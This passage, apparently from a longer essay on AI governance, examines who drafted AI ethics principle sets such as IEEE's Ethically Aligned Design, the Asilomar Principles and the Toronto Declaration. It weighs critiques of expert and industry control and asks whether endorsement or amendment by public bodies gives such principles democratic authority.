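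These sources mostly leave decisions about data to the individual it describes. This approach works less well for a family that shares one phone, or for a community that thinks its elders should decide who may use its health records. Another IEEE committee had recognized the general problem and wrote that the values to build into AI "are not universal, but rather largely specific to user communities".

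When readers called version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* too Western, IEEE accepted the criticism and recruited members from other regions. According to IEEE, the First Edition has a 32-page chapter on classical ethics, and its overview mentions Confucian, Shinto and Ubuntu ethics alongside Aristotle and Kant.

It is harder to show that the new members changed IEEE's position on personal data. Version 1 had recommended in a single chapter that individuals control their data, and the First Edition made this one of its eight general principles. The new members may have agreed, since people outside the West also want privacy, or they may equally have joined after the earlier members had settled the question.

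### Ethics as a matter for experts

Some critics saw a more fundamental problem than the choice of participants. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven statements on AI ethics, including the Montreal draft, the Toronto Declaration and texts from the Partnership on AI and OpenAI. They used frame analysis, a method for identifying which problems and solutions a text presents as common sense.

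Greene and colleagues concluded that the statements presented AI as everyone's concern but left only a small group of technical and legal experts to deal with it. "Experts make AI happen," they wrote, "Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." The Partnership on AI, for instance, listed its work with experts separately from its work with "other stakeholders", such as people who use AI products.

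They also argued that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without changing it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of police officials and AI researchers, but its chief executive said the board could not veto the company's plans.

Their other main finding was that the statements treated AI as inevitable, so the ethical question was how to build a system well, and hardly ever whether to build it. The Montreal workshop scenario about classroom bracelets fits this description.

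The criticism does not apply equally to every principle set. The sample ended in May 2018, so it includes the Montreal text from before the public workshops changed it and leaves out the Universal Guidelines, which ban some systems and require institutions to shut down others. Greene and colleagues also quoted the Toronto Declaration as asking companies to "consider not deploying" a system whose risks are too high, but its full text says they should not deploy it. The sample also leaves out Asilomar and IEEE, although the point about expert control fits Asilomar at least as well as Montreal.

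### Industry money and attendance

Blue and Hogan make the stronger charge that the Asilomar process helped industry control AI governance. They compare it with a 1975 conference at the same site, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, discussed safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference, later argued that scientists from public institutions should work with the public on regulation early, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late".

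By Berg's standard, the 2017 conference came too late. Three of the seven members of its scientific organising committee worked for Microsoft, Google or IBM. Attendees from companies were also numerous enough that they could probably have blocked any principle under the 90% rule.

The charge about funding is weaker. Conn lists five sponsors: Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, a research centre and the Open Philanthropy Project. None is a technology company, although several of the individuals had made fortunes in technology. Musk and Tallinn spoke on the superintelligence panel, and Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. If the sponsors influenced the list, they probably pushed it towards long-term risks rather than leniency for companies.

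Proving that companies weakened the text would require the votes on each principle and the rejected drafts. Knowing where the participants worked is not enough, since people do not always share their employer's interests. Luke Stark, for example, worked at Microsoft Research when he co-wrote the critique of expert-led ethics.

Hagendorff criticized the effect of guidelines rather than their authors' motives. He argued that science- and industry-led guidelines suggest to legislators that self-regulation is sufficient, and gave the Partnership on AI as his example. This is a reasonable criticism of the Partnership's voluntary tenets, but not of groups that wanted binding law.

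### Proposals, warnings and decisions

The simplest defence of the authors is that anyone may propose a norm. Amnesty International, for example, does not need to be elected to campaign against discrimination. On this view, authors need standing only in proportion to what they claim. The Toronto Declaration claimed to explain duties that states had already accepted by treaty, and the treaties gave it much of its authority. A group that claims to state the values all of humanity shares needs a stronger mandate.

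A defender could add that governments were free to reject the proposals, and often did. That freedom is a weaker check if the same people write the proposals and advise governments on them. Francesca Rossi helped to organise Asilomar and later sat on the European Commission's expert group. Two other attendees, Jack Clark and Verity Harding, joined the OECD's expert group. Even so, the check seems to have worked at the OECD, whose text omits Asilomar's longer-term principles.

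The best defence is that a warning can be correct even if the people who give it represent nobody. In 1974 a small group of scientists called for a pause in some DNA experiments, and two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. The Asilomar attendees named catastrophic risks and self-copying systems six years before the G7 and the governments at Bletchley Park addressed such dangers. A more representative group might not have named them.

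This defence covers the claim that a danger exists, but not the decision about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes. Those who would bear the risk have as much right to an opinion on that decision as those who discovered it.

### Whether adoption by an elected body is enough

An elected body that votes to endorse a set of principles can give them authority that their original authors lacked, but only on behalf of its own voters. When California's Legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles, its members answered to about 40 million people. A worker in Nairobi who labels data for a Californian company had no say in the drafting or the vote.

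Endorsement also does little to make up for what the drafters left out, because California's legislators accepted the 23 principles as they stood. A trade unionist at Asilomar, for example, might have proposed a duty to consult workers before an employer introduces AI. The legislators did not reject that idea, since it was not in the text they endorsed.

Being able to amend a text is therefore a better remedy than voting on a finished one. UNESCO's member states amended the experts' draft after a public consultation. That process represented far more of the world than any of the principle sets did, although some of the governments were not democratically elected.

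The Future of Life Institute has itself moved towards representation, with its 2025 US poll and the broader coalition behind the March 2026 declaration. A well-designed poll represents Americans much better than 156 invited guests do, but respondents can only answer the questions they are given, usually without hearing the arguments first.

An online consultation like Canada's in 2025 collects comments from thousands of people, but they choose to take part, so even large numbers do not make them representative. Blue and Hogan warn that public engagement can become an end in itself and replace political decisions about AI. A government can reduce that danger by consulting people before it settles the text and by explaining which proposals it rejected.
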